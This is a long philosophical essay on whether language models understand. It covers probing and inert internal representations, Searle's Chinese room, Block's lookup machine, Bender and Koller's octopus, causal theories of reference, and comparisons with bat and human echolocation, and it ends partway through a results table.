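There are three solutions (x, y, z): (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, and this unchanged solution gives 13 = 3² + 2². Whenever the number of solutions is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, because an odd number of solutions cannot all pair off. Zagier showed that the number is always odd by using another, much stranger pairing that leaves exactly one solution unpaired. Checking that pairing takes only algebra, yet many mathematicians who can check it struggle to understand the proof.

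In this example, the step-by-step model leaves out the plan, which is to pair off the same set in two ways. Gupta and Pruthi borrow a list of abilities from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad. Someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why a construction was natural to try, and outline the strategy.

The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump to a lower one. Someone could picture these jumps in detail without knowing why Bohr proposed them. Atoms emit light only at particular frequencies, while the physics of the time predicted a continuous spread. Bohr's theory explains these frequencies because each jump releases a fixed amount of energy, which determines the frequency of the light. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper, who held that understanding a theory requires knowing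 what problem it was meant to solve.

This case is weaker than the others because it changes what has to be understood. Understanding Bohr's theory as a solution to a problem requires knowing the problem. But the model in the example represents atoms, and one may still understand atoms without understanding the history of a theory about them.

### Would richer representations be enough?

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that the domino model should represent primality too. They argue that if any abstraction can count as a state, no failure could count against the world-model view, because its defenders could always add another state. The view would then explain understanding only by building it into the states.

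This is a good answer to someone who adds states after each failure, but not to a claim about a particular network, which researchers can test. They could train a network to predict the domino computer, probe it for whether the input number is prime, and edit the state the probe identifies. If the network then predicted that the other stretch would fall, that would be evidence that it represents primality and uses that representation. The network might well fail this test. Nanda's group did something similar when it located and removed the circles in the addition network.

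The dominoes and the proofs show that tracking low-level states is not enough for understanding, but they leave open whether representing the principle or the plan would be. Still, Gupta and Pruthi are right that "it has a world model" tells us very little about whether a system understands until someone specifies what the world model represents.

### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants the defender much more by supposing that a system has a rich representation and uses it to reach new and correct conclusions. Wu then asks what else we would be justified in saying about the system.

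Imagine two systems that hold the same accurate map of six places and use the same method for finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never noticed. Both then receive reports about a new set of passages between six places, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference.

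Wu adds that a system may learn a rule when someone states it but be unable to find the same rule from examples. For instance, the system can classify every device correctly after being told that a device belongs to some category if it has a charge and either a trigger or a gate. But it may fail to find that rule from labelled devices, even when they rule out every alternative.

Language models learn largely from texts in which other people have recorded what they found out. On Wu's view this doesn't count against them, because an inherited map can support real reasoning and even discoveries. It only means that the ability to make such a map needs evidence of its own. Wu sorts the possible evidence into five kinds:

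| Evidence about a system | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state tracks something across different presentations and affects the output, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature | Recognising that thing | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| A known procedure applies a rule or map, as in the addition network | Correct answers in the same domain, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or map |
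| The system repeatedly learns from complete statements, such as the rules of a new game | Learning from instruction | Learning from examples |
| The system repeatedly learns from examples that settle the answer | Learning from such examples | Choosing what to observe |
| The system keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | Remembering across interruptions of that kind | Building up knowledge over longer periods |

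Wu's argument is more useful as a warning about phrases such as "the model learned the concept", which may suggest that the model could find other concepts by itself. Wu does not offer it as a theory of what understanding or possessing a concept requires, and it should not be read as one, since a commuter can understand how the lines of the London Underground connect without being able to survey the Paris Métro.

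### Representations that a system does not use

A law that a system encodes but never applies adds nothing to its understanding. Suppose someone adds a row containing the formula d = ½gt² to LOOK-UP, and the program never reads it. An inspector could now find the law of falling bodies inside LOOK-UP, but the program would still fail when asked about 2.5 seconds, and nobody would say it understood falling any better than before.

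Defenders of sufficiency can accept this, because if a representation has to guide behaviour, the extra row is not a representation. Real networks contain similar cases. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined networks trained on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])". Probes could read off each bracket's nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the states for depth and distance had almost no effect on the networks' performance, while blocking access to the bracket that had to close next ruined it.

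The student who recites Newton's law but misapplies it is a harder case. The student's brain uses the encoded law to guide the recitation, but not where understanding would require it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found something similar in language models. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence in which each word came from a square next to the previous word's. As the models read on, their internal states for neighbouring words became more alike, so their activity reflected the layout of the grid.

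When the models continued the sequence directly, they usually chose a word that was next to the last one. When they had to continue a sequence from a user's message in their reply, they struggled, though they had encoded the grid just as well. The researchers also showed them examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and asked them to apply it to another word. The openly available models got about 40 percent right on a grid of 16 words and generally did poorly on larger ones. Some exceeded 75 percent when the researchers listed the coordinates of each word, so trouble with the rule cannot fully explain the failure. Lepori's group calls a representation "inert" in a given context if it has no causal effect on the response. The most capable reasoning models they tried did better, but not reliably.

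Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved performance in nine models from seven families by giving them several complete demonstrations before the test, each with its own arrangement of words and its own solved examples. In the models they probed, the grid was no easier to decode than before, but its representation had moved to different directions in the models' activity, and erasing it now did more damage. The demonstrations apparently improved the models' use of the map rather than the map itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent in a simple grid world. After the agent had reasoned, its actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise.

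A model can fail because it lacks a representation or because it doesn't use one it has. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) studied a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as a failure to develop internal representations of gravitational forces. That network needed a better representation, whereas the models that read about the grid already had a good one.

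The grid results create a difficulty for Moore. If reliability is necessary for understanding and the right representation is sufficient, then every system with the right representation must be reliable, but the models that encoded the grid were not. Moore could answer that their map was too unlike a person's, but it is more plausible that a representation is sufficient only if the system can use it whenever it is relevant. Beckmann and Queloz need a similar condition. They report that some language models contain a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, but that other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the content is, often override it. The model as a whole therefore does not reason by the principle that the circuit may embody.

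### Definitions that close the gap, and definitions that don't

Having the right representations can be enough for understanding on a model-based account that requires the system to use them, such as Freeborn's, which requires the system to derive its answers from its model. On the compression account, the addition network's representation is also enough, because the network recovers all 12,769 sums from one compact procedure. The result is mixed on Wilkenfeld's earlier proposal, because the network can apply its representation to new pairs of numbers but cannot adjust it to a new modulus.

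If understanding is an ability, a representation can explain that ability or be evidence of it, but is never itself the understanding. Whether a model that has a representation also understands then depends on which abilities count. The domino model understands its machine if it only needs to predict how the dominoes fall, but not if it must also recognise the same computation in water pipes.

Accounts that treat understanding as a kind of knowledge leave a gap between representing something and understanding it, and so does Hills's account, because a system can represent a principle and even use it without believing it. Strevens's simple view also leaves this gap until someone explains what grasping adds to representing. On his later view, grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it, so researchers could try to close the gap by testing for that ability. If understanding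 requires conscious experience, the gap would remain however rich and well used a network's representations were, unless representing things in the right way is itself enough for such experience, as some philosophers believe.

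## Can a system give all the right answers and understand nothing?

A network can represent something well and still answer wrongly because it doesn't use that representation. Conversely, some philosophers and linguists think a system could answer every question correctly without understanding any of them. Their best-known arguments are thought experiments about a man in a locked room, a machine with an enormous list, and an octopus.

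### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was responding to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most readers infer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves that out. The program could make such inferences, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories. Searle argued that it did not:

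1. Suppose that someone locks Searle, who knows no Chinese, in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives more Chinese writing, which is in fact a story, and rules in English for matching its symbols to the earlier ones by shape alone.
3. He then receives some questions about the story, also in Chinese, and rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't know that they are answers.
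5. He still does not understand a word of the Chinese.
6. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program is not enough for understanding.

If the people outside send stories and questions in English instead, his answers are no better, but he knows what the words mean. Searle argues that a program has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols, but the symbols don't stand for anything.

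According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Someone might say his head would then contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if anything we can describe as handling information might understand things, then his stomach might too.

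Searle's answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The same inference fails for computers, because one computer can simulate another that may open files the first cannot. This doesn't prove that the memorised system understands Chinese, only that the man's ignorance doesn't rule it out. Searle's answer therefore assumes what it should prove, which is his own complaint about the systems reply.

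The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, because it adds a causal connection to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows rules as before. His conclusion about the robot again depends on what the man inside it understands.

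In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim argues that the Chinese room argument persuades people because they picture a fixed book of human-written rules for symbols that have no relation to one another. A language model instead learns its own procedures during training, and its internal states for related things are also related. Kim concludes only that the rulebook picture does not fit these models, and does not claim that they understand.

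Picturing a neural network instead of a rulebook makes Searle's conclusion less obvious, but it doesn't answer his argument. After training, a model's weights are fixed numbers, and a person could in principle do its arithmetic by hand. With 100 billion weights, each token would take about 200 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 6,000 years at one per second. Searle had already imagined a similar case, in which a man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes that copies every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain. He denied that either the man or the pipes would understand Chinese.

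So the argument applies to present models if it applies to anything. But its conclusion would be the same whether a program failed every test or passed them all, so we can't learn anything about language models in particular from it. Searle thinks machines can understand, since "we are precisely such machines", but only if they have the causal powers of a brain and not just the right program. He also links understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject that link might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

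### A machine that looks up every conversation

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument goes like this:

1. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour, because English has a finite number of words.
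2. A large team could in principle list all those in which one side's remarks are always sensible.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.
5. The machine therefore replies sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge types.
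6. It nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking.
7. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block thinks the listing machine's intelligence is really its programmers', but he doesn't think this is true of every machine. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own however much our parents did to develop it. When the listing machine makes a clever pun, though, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the listing machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

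Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but someone who heard only the poetry could not tell that it came from the friend. If "behaviour" includes where the words came from, then the answers alone don't show whether the machine is intelligent, which is most of what Block wanted to establish.

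Block's argument depends on our agreeing that the machine is unintelligent. The case is a problem for defenders of an ability-based account of understanding, because they have to say that the machine understands English. They could add a requirement that the system work without a gigantic search. Block points out that this is a condition on how the system works, so they would be giving up the claim that only abilities matter.

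### Why a language model can't be Block's machine

Block needs his machine only to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. Whether one could be built matters, though, if someone suggests that a language model is such a machine.

Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A 100-word exchange could consist of five such sentences, which gives

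(10¹⁵)⁵ = 10⁷⁵

possible exchanges, or 10¹⁵⁰ if we count every grammatical sentence. Many of the 10⁷⁵ would be incoherent. If only one sensible sentence in a million fits what came before it, 10⁵¹ remain.

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has room for 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if it could store a whole exchange in one bit, it could hold fewer than one in 10³⁷ of the coherent exchanges.

Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But with 10¹⁵ possible opening sentences, it would need 10¹⁵ replies for its first turn alone. At one bit each, they would take up about 60 times the model's storage. For an hour of conversation, which Block puts at 100 sentences, the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

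A model can therefore have stored replies to only a tiny fraction of what people might say to it. If it replies sensibly to sentences that a tester has just made up, it must be using something more general than a list, though this could still be quite shallow. Block suggests that a machine might do as well as most people with a smaller list and a "bag of tricks", like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. That program looked for key words, and when someone mentioned their father it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The arithmetic rules out a complete list, but to rule out tricks like these, researchers need evidence about a model's internal structure, such as the evidence from the Othello network.

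### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the worry to language models. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which relates the form to something outside language. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something that a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, and they illustrate the argument with a story:

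1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable.
2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well enough.
4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did.
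5. A bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help.
6. O had access only to form and so did not learn meaning. The same is true of a language model trained only to predict text.

Searle and Block imagine systems that succeed, but the octopus eventually fails. Bender and Koller expected language models to fail too. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, what to do about the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually give sensible advice when asked this sort of question, so GPT-2's failure is not evidence against them.

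Bender and Koller wrote that if a system trained only on form learned to translate accurately, this might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply is consistent and lets them keep their conclusion, but it makes the octopus's failure irrelevant. Their argument then depends on their definition of meaning and on the claim that text contains too little information for a system to learn meaning from it.

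Bender and Koller support that claim with the example of a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub but never shown one running. They think it would be absurd to expect the model to work out what a new program does. But they concede that those programs include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and that a learner able to recognise the tests would have some contact with meaning. Ordinary writing contains similar pairs, such as a weather forecast and the next day's report of a storm. They also limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text, so it does not directly cover current models that have also learned from images, from people's rankings of their answers or from the results of running code.

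Other critics reject the definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in *distributional semantics*, a word's relations to other words determine its meaning, and a model has plenty of information about those relations. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt (2025) responds to an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. If you have never come across a shehnai but hear that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, you learn something about what "shehnai" means. Durt objects that this works only because you already understand words like "oboe", and that you came to understand words by living among people and things. A model has only what Durt calls "co-text", the text around a word.

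Durt is probably right about how people learn from definitions, but that doesn't show that nothing else can learn meaning from text. Durt argues for the broader claim by imagining a person who has only relations between meaningless symbols and comparing that person to the man in the Chinese room. The restatement therefore has the same weakness as Searle's argument, since Durt also infers what a whole system lacks from what a person inside it would lack.

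### Does a model's "Napoleon" refer to Napoleon?

Durt, Bender and Koller all think that a model's words lack contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the words may already have that contact through their history. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has done so even though he has only just read the sentence and knows nothing else about Peano.

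Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke got it from people who used it for Peano, who got it from others, and so on back to the man himself. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this causal-history view in the 1970s. On this view, we can refer to Napoleon without having met him, and a model's word "Napoleon" could also refer to him, through the people who wrote its training text.

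Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and exchanges messages through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to use the screen fluently, most people would say that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The example shows that reference does not require ordinary contact with the world. But Izzy is a human with thoughts and wishes, such as wanting to get out, and critics doubt that a model has anything similar. Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether models belong to our linguistic community in the way the view requires.

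### The aardvark and the bat

Kripke thought that to inherit a name's reference, you must intend to use the name as the people you heard it from did. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very undemanding intention might be enough, one that a small child could have without being able to describe it.

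Steffen Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no intentions but argues that they don't need any. His later defence, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, explains that Kripke's intention serves to exclude cases like the aardvark. People can start using a name differently, so something has to keep their use in line with past use. Engineers design a model to carry on using words as its training text does, and Koch thinks this design does the same job. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false.

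The strongest recent case on the other side is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a baseball bat. Most people would say she is wrong, even though her words are true on the other meaning, because her intention settles what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing settles what its "bat" means. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean endlessly many things across possible languages. If they are right, a chatbot never gives right answers, only strings that we treat as right answers by pretending that someone meant them.

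They don't require the intention to be conscious. Sita's word means the animal because a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak. They deny that a model has anything comparable, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. The input is the same, but each layer of a transformer then combines it with information from the surrounding words, so the later activity can differ. Researchers can investigate whether a model has separate states for the two kinds of bat, and whether the right one leads it to write the word. Finding such states would not prove that the model has intentions, but it would undermine this reason for denying that it does.

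Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writing had the same statistical patterns as English, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So the weights alone do not determine what the words refer to, but on the causal-history view, neither do the states of a human brain. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. People there who knew no chemistry could be just like us inside, yet their word "water" would refer to their liquid, not ours.

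### Would a camera help?

Another objection is that words must connect to perception and action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. The philosopher Mitchell Green, replying to Koch, adds that a model without perception cannot describe a beach ball in front of it as red. Koch accepts this but notes that the causal-history view was meant for speakers who cannot pick out what they are talking about, like Putnam with elms.

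*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models which also process images could ground their words in something other than text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that such proposals confuse two questions, whether a word is linked to what it stands for and whether it is linked to sensations or movements. They hold that a word can have the first link without the second, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Searle's answer to the robot reply supports the claim that a camera isn't sufficient, because it only sends the man in the room more symbols. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* warns that an inherited link may not be sufficient either, if a model's states must also have the function of tracking the world.

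Even if the causal-history reply shows that a model's words refer, it doesn't show that the model understands them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that the reply makes reference look "too thin", just a causal chain from a word back through the training text to an object. Luke's word refers to Peano, though Luke understands hardly anything about Peano or incompleteness. If reference is that easy, a model's "Napoleon" can refer to Napoleon while the model understands nothing about him.

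### What right answers can still tell us

A system can give all the right answers without understanding anything, unless understanding is just the ability to give them, in which case having a long enough list of answers would count as understanding. But none of these arguments shows that language models lack understanding. A language model is too small to store Block's list, it may have learned from much more than the octopus did, and Searle's argument gives no reason to treat it differently from any other program.

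Answers can still be evidence, but how much they tell us about a model depends on which tricks and shortcuts someone has ruled out.

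## What does the comparison with bat echolocation show?

Suppose someone has ruled out the tricks and shortcuts, so that a language model's right answers come from a real grasp of the subject. That grasp might still be very unlike ours. Bats are a natural way to make this point, because they find their way around by listening to echoes:

1. A bat and a sighted person can both cross a cluttered room without hitting anything.
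2. The bat does it by hearing echoes, and the person does it by seeing.
3. So equal success at a task does not show that two creatures grasp things in the same way.
4. Language models succeed at many tasks that people do by understanding.
5. So their success does not show that they grasp those things as we do.

These steps are a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) comes close, using bats to illustrate the claim that the world "does not present itself to all organisms in exactly the same way". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) treats language models as alien minds and cites Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"

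The argument works only if the bat and the person grasp the room differently, and having different senses does not guarantee that. You can find out that a kettle is boiling by hearing it or by seeing the steam, and you learn the same thing either way. Whether the bat's case is like this depends on what bats learn from echoes.

### How a bat finds a wall

A bat gives a short, high-pitched call, which bounces off whatever is in front of it. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second and has to go out and back. If the echo returns after t seconds, the distance to the object in metres is

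d = 343 × t / 2.

If a bat hears the echo from a wall 10 milliseconds after calling, the wall is about 1.7 metres away. When the delay is 5.8 milliseconds, the wall is a metre away. The bat judges direction from differences between the echoes at its two ears. According to *Echolocating bats can use acoustic landmarks*, bats can judge direction to within about 1 degree horizontally and 3 degrees vertically. At 1.7 metres, 1 degree is about 3 centimetres.

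Bats can also see. In *It's not black or white* (2013), Boonman, Bar-On and colleagues compared the two senses in two species. Echolocation was better for detecting small insects, even when there was still some light, and vision was better for distant parts of the landscape. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), researchers moved wild bats to a new place and interfered with their other senses. The bats still worked out where they were and navigated several kilometres by echolocation alone, though they did better when they could also see.

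One way to test whether a bat perceives objects, and not just echoes, is to see whether it can recognise by sight something it has previously perceived only by echolocation. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, tried this with Egyptian fruit bats. *Fruit bats can transform echoes into images* (2019), a university's account of the work, describes how they trained bats in complete darkness to distinguish a smooth object from one with holes in it. When they turned on the lights and prevented the bats from using echolocation, the bats could still use what they had learned from the echoes. But when the objects were a triangle and a cylinder, the bats relied on vision and could not do the task in the dark. The bats can therefore carry some information from one sense to the other, but the word "images" in the headline overstates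 the evidence.

Bats can also misinterpret what they hear. In *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (Danilovich, Shalev and colleagues, 2020), bats flew down a corridor blocked by a large wall that returned only a weak echo. They crashed into the wall, although their calls showed that they had detected it. In nature, large objects usually return strong echoes, and the bats apparently couldn't make sense of one that didn't. People make a similar mistake with very clean glass doors. Adult bats could learn the new combination of large size and weak echo.

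These crashes are good evidence for the argument's claim that equal success can hide a difference. The bat and the person do equally well in an ordinary room, but only the bat crashes in a room with unusual walls. The crashes also suggest that bats represent walls, since a bat that misperceives a wall must have some internal state that can be wrong about what is there.

Success may also depend more on memory than on perception. In experiments reported in *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, fruit bats learned in the light to land on a perch. When researchers retested them in the dark and moved the perch 15 centimetres, the bats landed on it in only half the trials and pointed their sonar at its new position in only 5 percent. If the perch had not moved, researchers might have credited echolocation with landings that the bats made largely from memory.

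### What Nagel argued

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's well-known 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" is about conscious experience, not understanding. In a passage that Inside Higher Ed quotes, Nagel calls bat sonar "clearly a form of perception", but says it works unlike any sense we have, so we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can imagine. In a passage that Public Radio East (2013) quotes, he argues that if you picture yourself hanging upside down in an attic, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does, not "what it is like for a bat to be a bat", which is what he wanted to know.

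Nagel's essay supports a conclusion about understanding only if we add the premise that understanding a thing requires having the right experiences. Without that premise, the essay doesn't imply that the bat fails to grasp the room, or that zoologists fail to understand how bats navigate. Nagel also assumed that bats have experiences, an assumption the philosopher Kathleen Akins later questioned.

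### Akins's control panel

Akins argued in 1993 that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* sets out and criticises her argument. Akins imagines a tiny pilot in the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who steers by dials that show a target's direction, its distance and whether it is good to eat. A fairly simple control system connected to the dials could do the pilot's job, for example by turning the bat sharply upwards whenever something large looms ahead. Such a bat would not need to represent moths or trees. Akins concludes that if the bat does not perceive objects, it may have no point of view either.

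If Akins is right, the bat crosses the room without grasping that there are any objects in it. A critic could then draw a much stronger conclusion about language models, that they answer questions without grasping that there is anything the questions are about.

*Strong Neurophilosophy* gives several reasons to doubt the control panel view. If a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the chase as though it remembers its target, whereas a bat following a fixed script would go back to searching. Bats change their course and calls when researchers put a new obstacle in their flight path, and they react less as they get used to it. They also use trees, fences and rocks as landmarks. Akins presented her view only as a reasonable reading of the evidence, admitted that bats adapt to their situation, and had no reply to Nagel's original puzzle.

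The 2024 homing study also counts against her, because a bat relying only on reflexes could hardly work out where it was after someone had moved it. Bats probably represent objects and places, though simple rules might still control parts of an insect chase, which lasts about half a second. Whether representing them makes a bat conscious depends on one's theory of consciousness.

### Turning the comparison round

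A zoologist who studies bats knows echolocation only by description. She can calculate the distance to a wall from the delay of an echo and predict which walls a bat will hit, but she doesn't know what it is like to use sonar. A language model trained on text is in a similar position with human sight and touch, because all its information about them comes from what people write.

*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) appeals in this way to Nagel and also to the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argued that she would learn something new when she first saw red. If he is right, a model that had read everything about colour would still lack what Mary learned.

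A zoologist who studies echolocation understands it far better than any bat does. She can explain why a weak echo from a large wall misleads the bat, which the bat cannot do. She does not know how sonar feels, but that is a different thing to understand. By the same reasoning, a model might understand why the sky is blue without knowing what blue looks like.

The zoologist can also draw on experience that a text-trained model lacks, since she has heard echoes in tunnels and knows what it is to perceive a wall. In *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, McGinn claims that bats know what it is like to be human because they have all our senses and one more. A text-trained model has none of our senses, so the zoologist's success in understanding sonar does not guarantee that a model could understand sight.

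### Colour knowledge without sight

People who are blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what others say. If understanding colour words depended on seeing colours, these people should understand such words badly. Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human-like understanding of language depends on sensing and moving, a language model trained only on text cannot have it.

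In a study published in 2021, the psychologist Marina Bedny's group asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of real and imaginary objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Some of the blind participants could therefore explain why such objects match in colour without knowing which colour they are, unlike the boy whose house burned down, who knew a fact but had no explanation for it.

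Brain research provides similar evidence. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe earlier studies in which blind and sighted people seemed to represent the colours of objects in the same way. In blind people, the visual cortex did not represent colour, but a part of the brain important for language and abstract concepts did.

So people can understand a good deal about colour without seeing it, but the evidence does not show that they could do so without any senses. Blind people touch ripe and unripe fruit, feel dark surfaces warm up in the sun, and live among sighted people who use colours for a purpose. A model trained on text has only reports of such things.

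### People who echolocate

Some blind people echolocate by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. Daniel Kish, one of the best known, can ride a mountain bike this way, and according to Prospect he describes each click as a snapshot of his surroundings. *Visual sensory stimulation interferes with people's ability to echolocate object size* notes that sighted people with normal hearing can also learn to echolocate, though blind people are better at it on average.

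In *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) scanned the brains of two blind experts while they listened to recordings of their own echolocation. Some recordings contained clicks and echoes, while others had similar sounds without the echoes. Activity differed between the two in the calcarine cortex, which handles signals from the eyes in sighted people, but the researchers found no difference in the auditory cortex. It's hard to generalise from two people, and activity in a "visual" area does not prove that they experience anything like seeing.

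Behaviour is better evidence of what echolocators perceive. *Object recognition via echoes* reports that echolocators show size constancy: an object seems to stay the same size as its distance changes. If they perceived only the echo, the object should seem to shrink as it gets farther away, because the echo changes with distance. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, people located objects more accurately after more clicks, and their brain activity suggested that they were combining information across clicks.

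A blind echolocator and a sighted person can both tell you that there is a wall two metres ahead and a doorway to its left, and both can work out that a sofa won't fit through the doorway. They perceive the room differently, and the sighted person also knows what colour it is, but most of what they understand about it is the same. This is a problem for anyone who takes the bat to show that different senses bring different understanding. Equal success at a task therefore does not settle whether two minds understand something differently.

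### What models recover from words

If a text-trained model has only descriptions of the senses to learn from, how much can it learn from them? *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The human ratings came from earlier projects, in which 829 people, and then another 3,500, rated words on various scales. Xu's group gave the same instructions to four models: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

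Seven of the scales covered properties not directly about the senses or the body, such as how exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine what it refers to. Six covered experience through the senses, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it. The other five covered experience through movement, such as how much you experience a flower by moving your torso.

People don't agree perfectly with one another about such things, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

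| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
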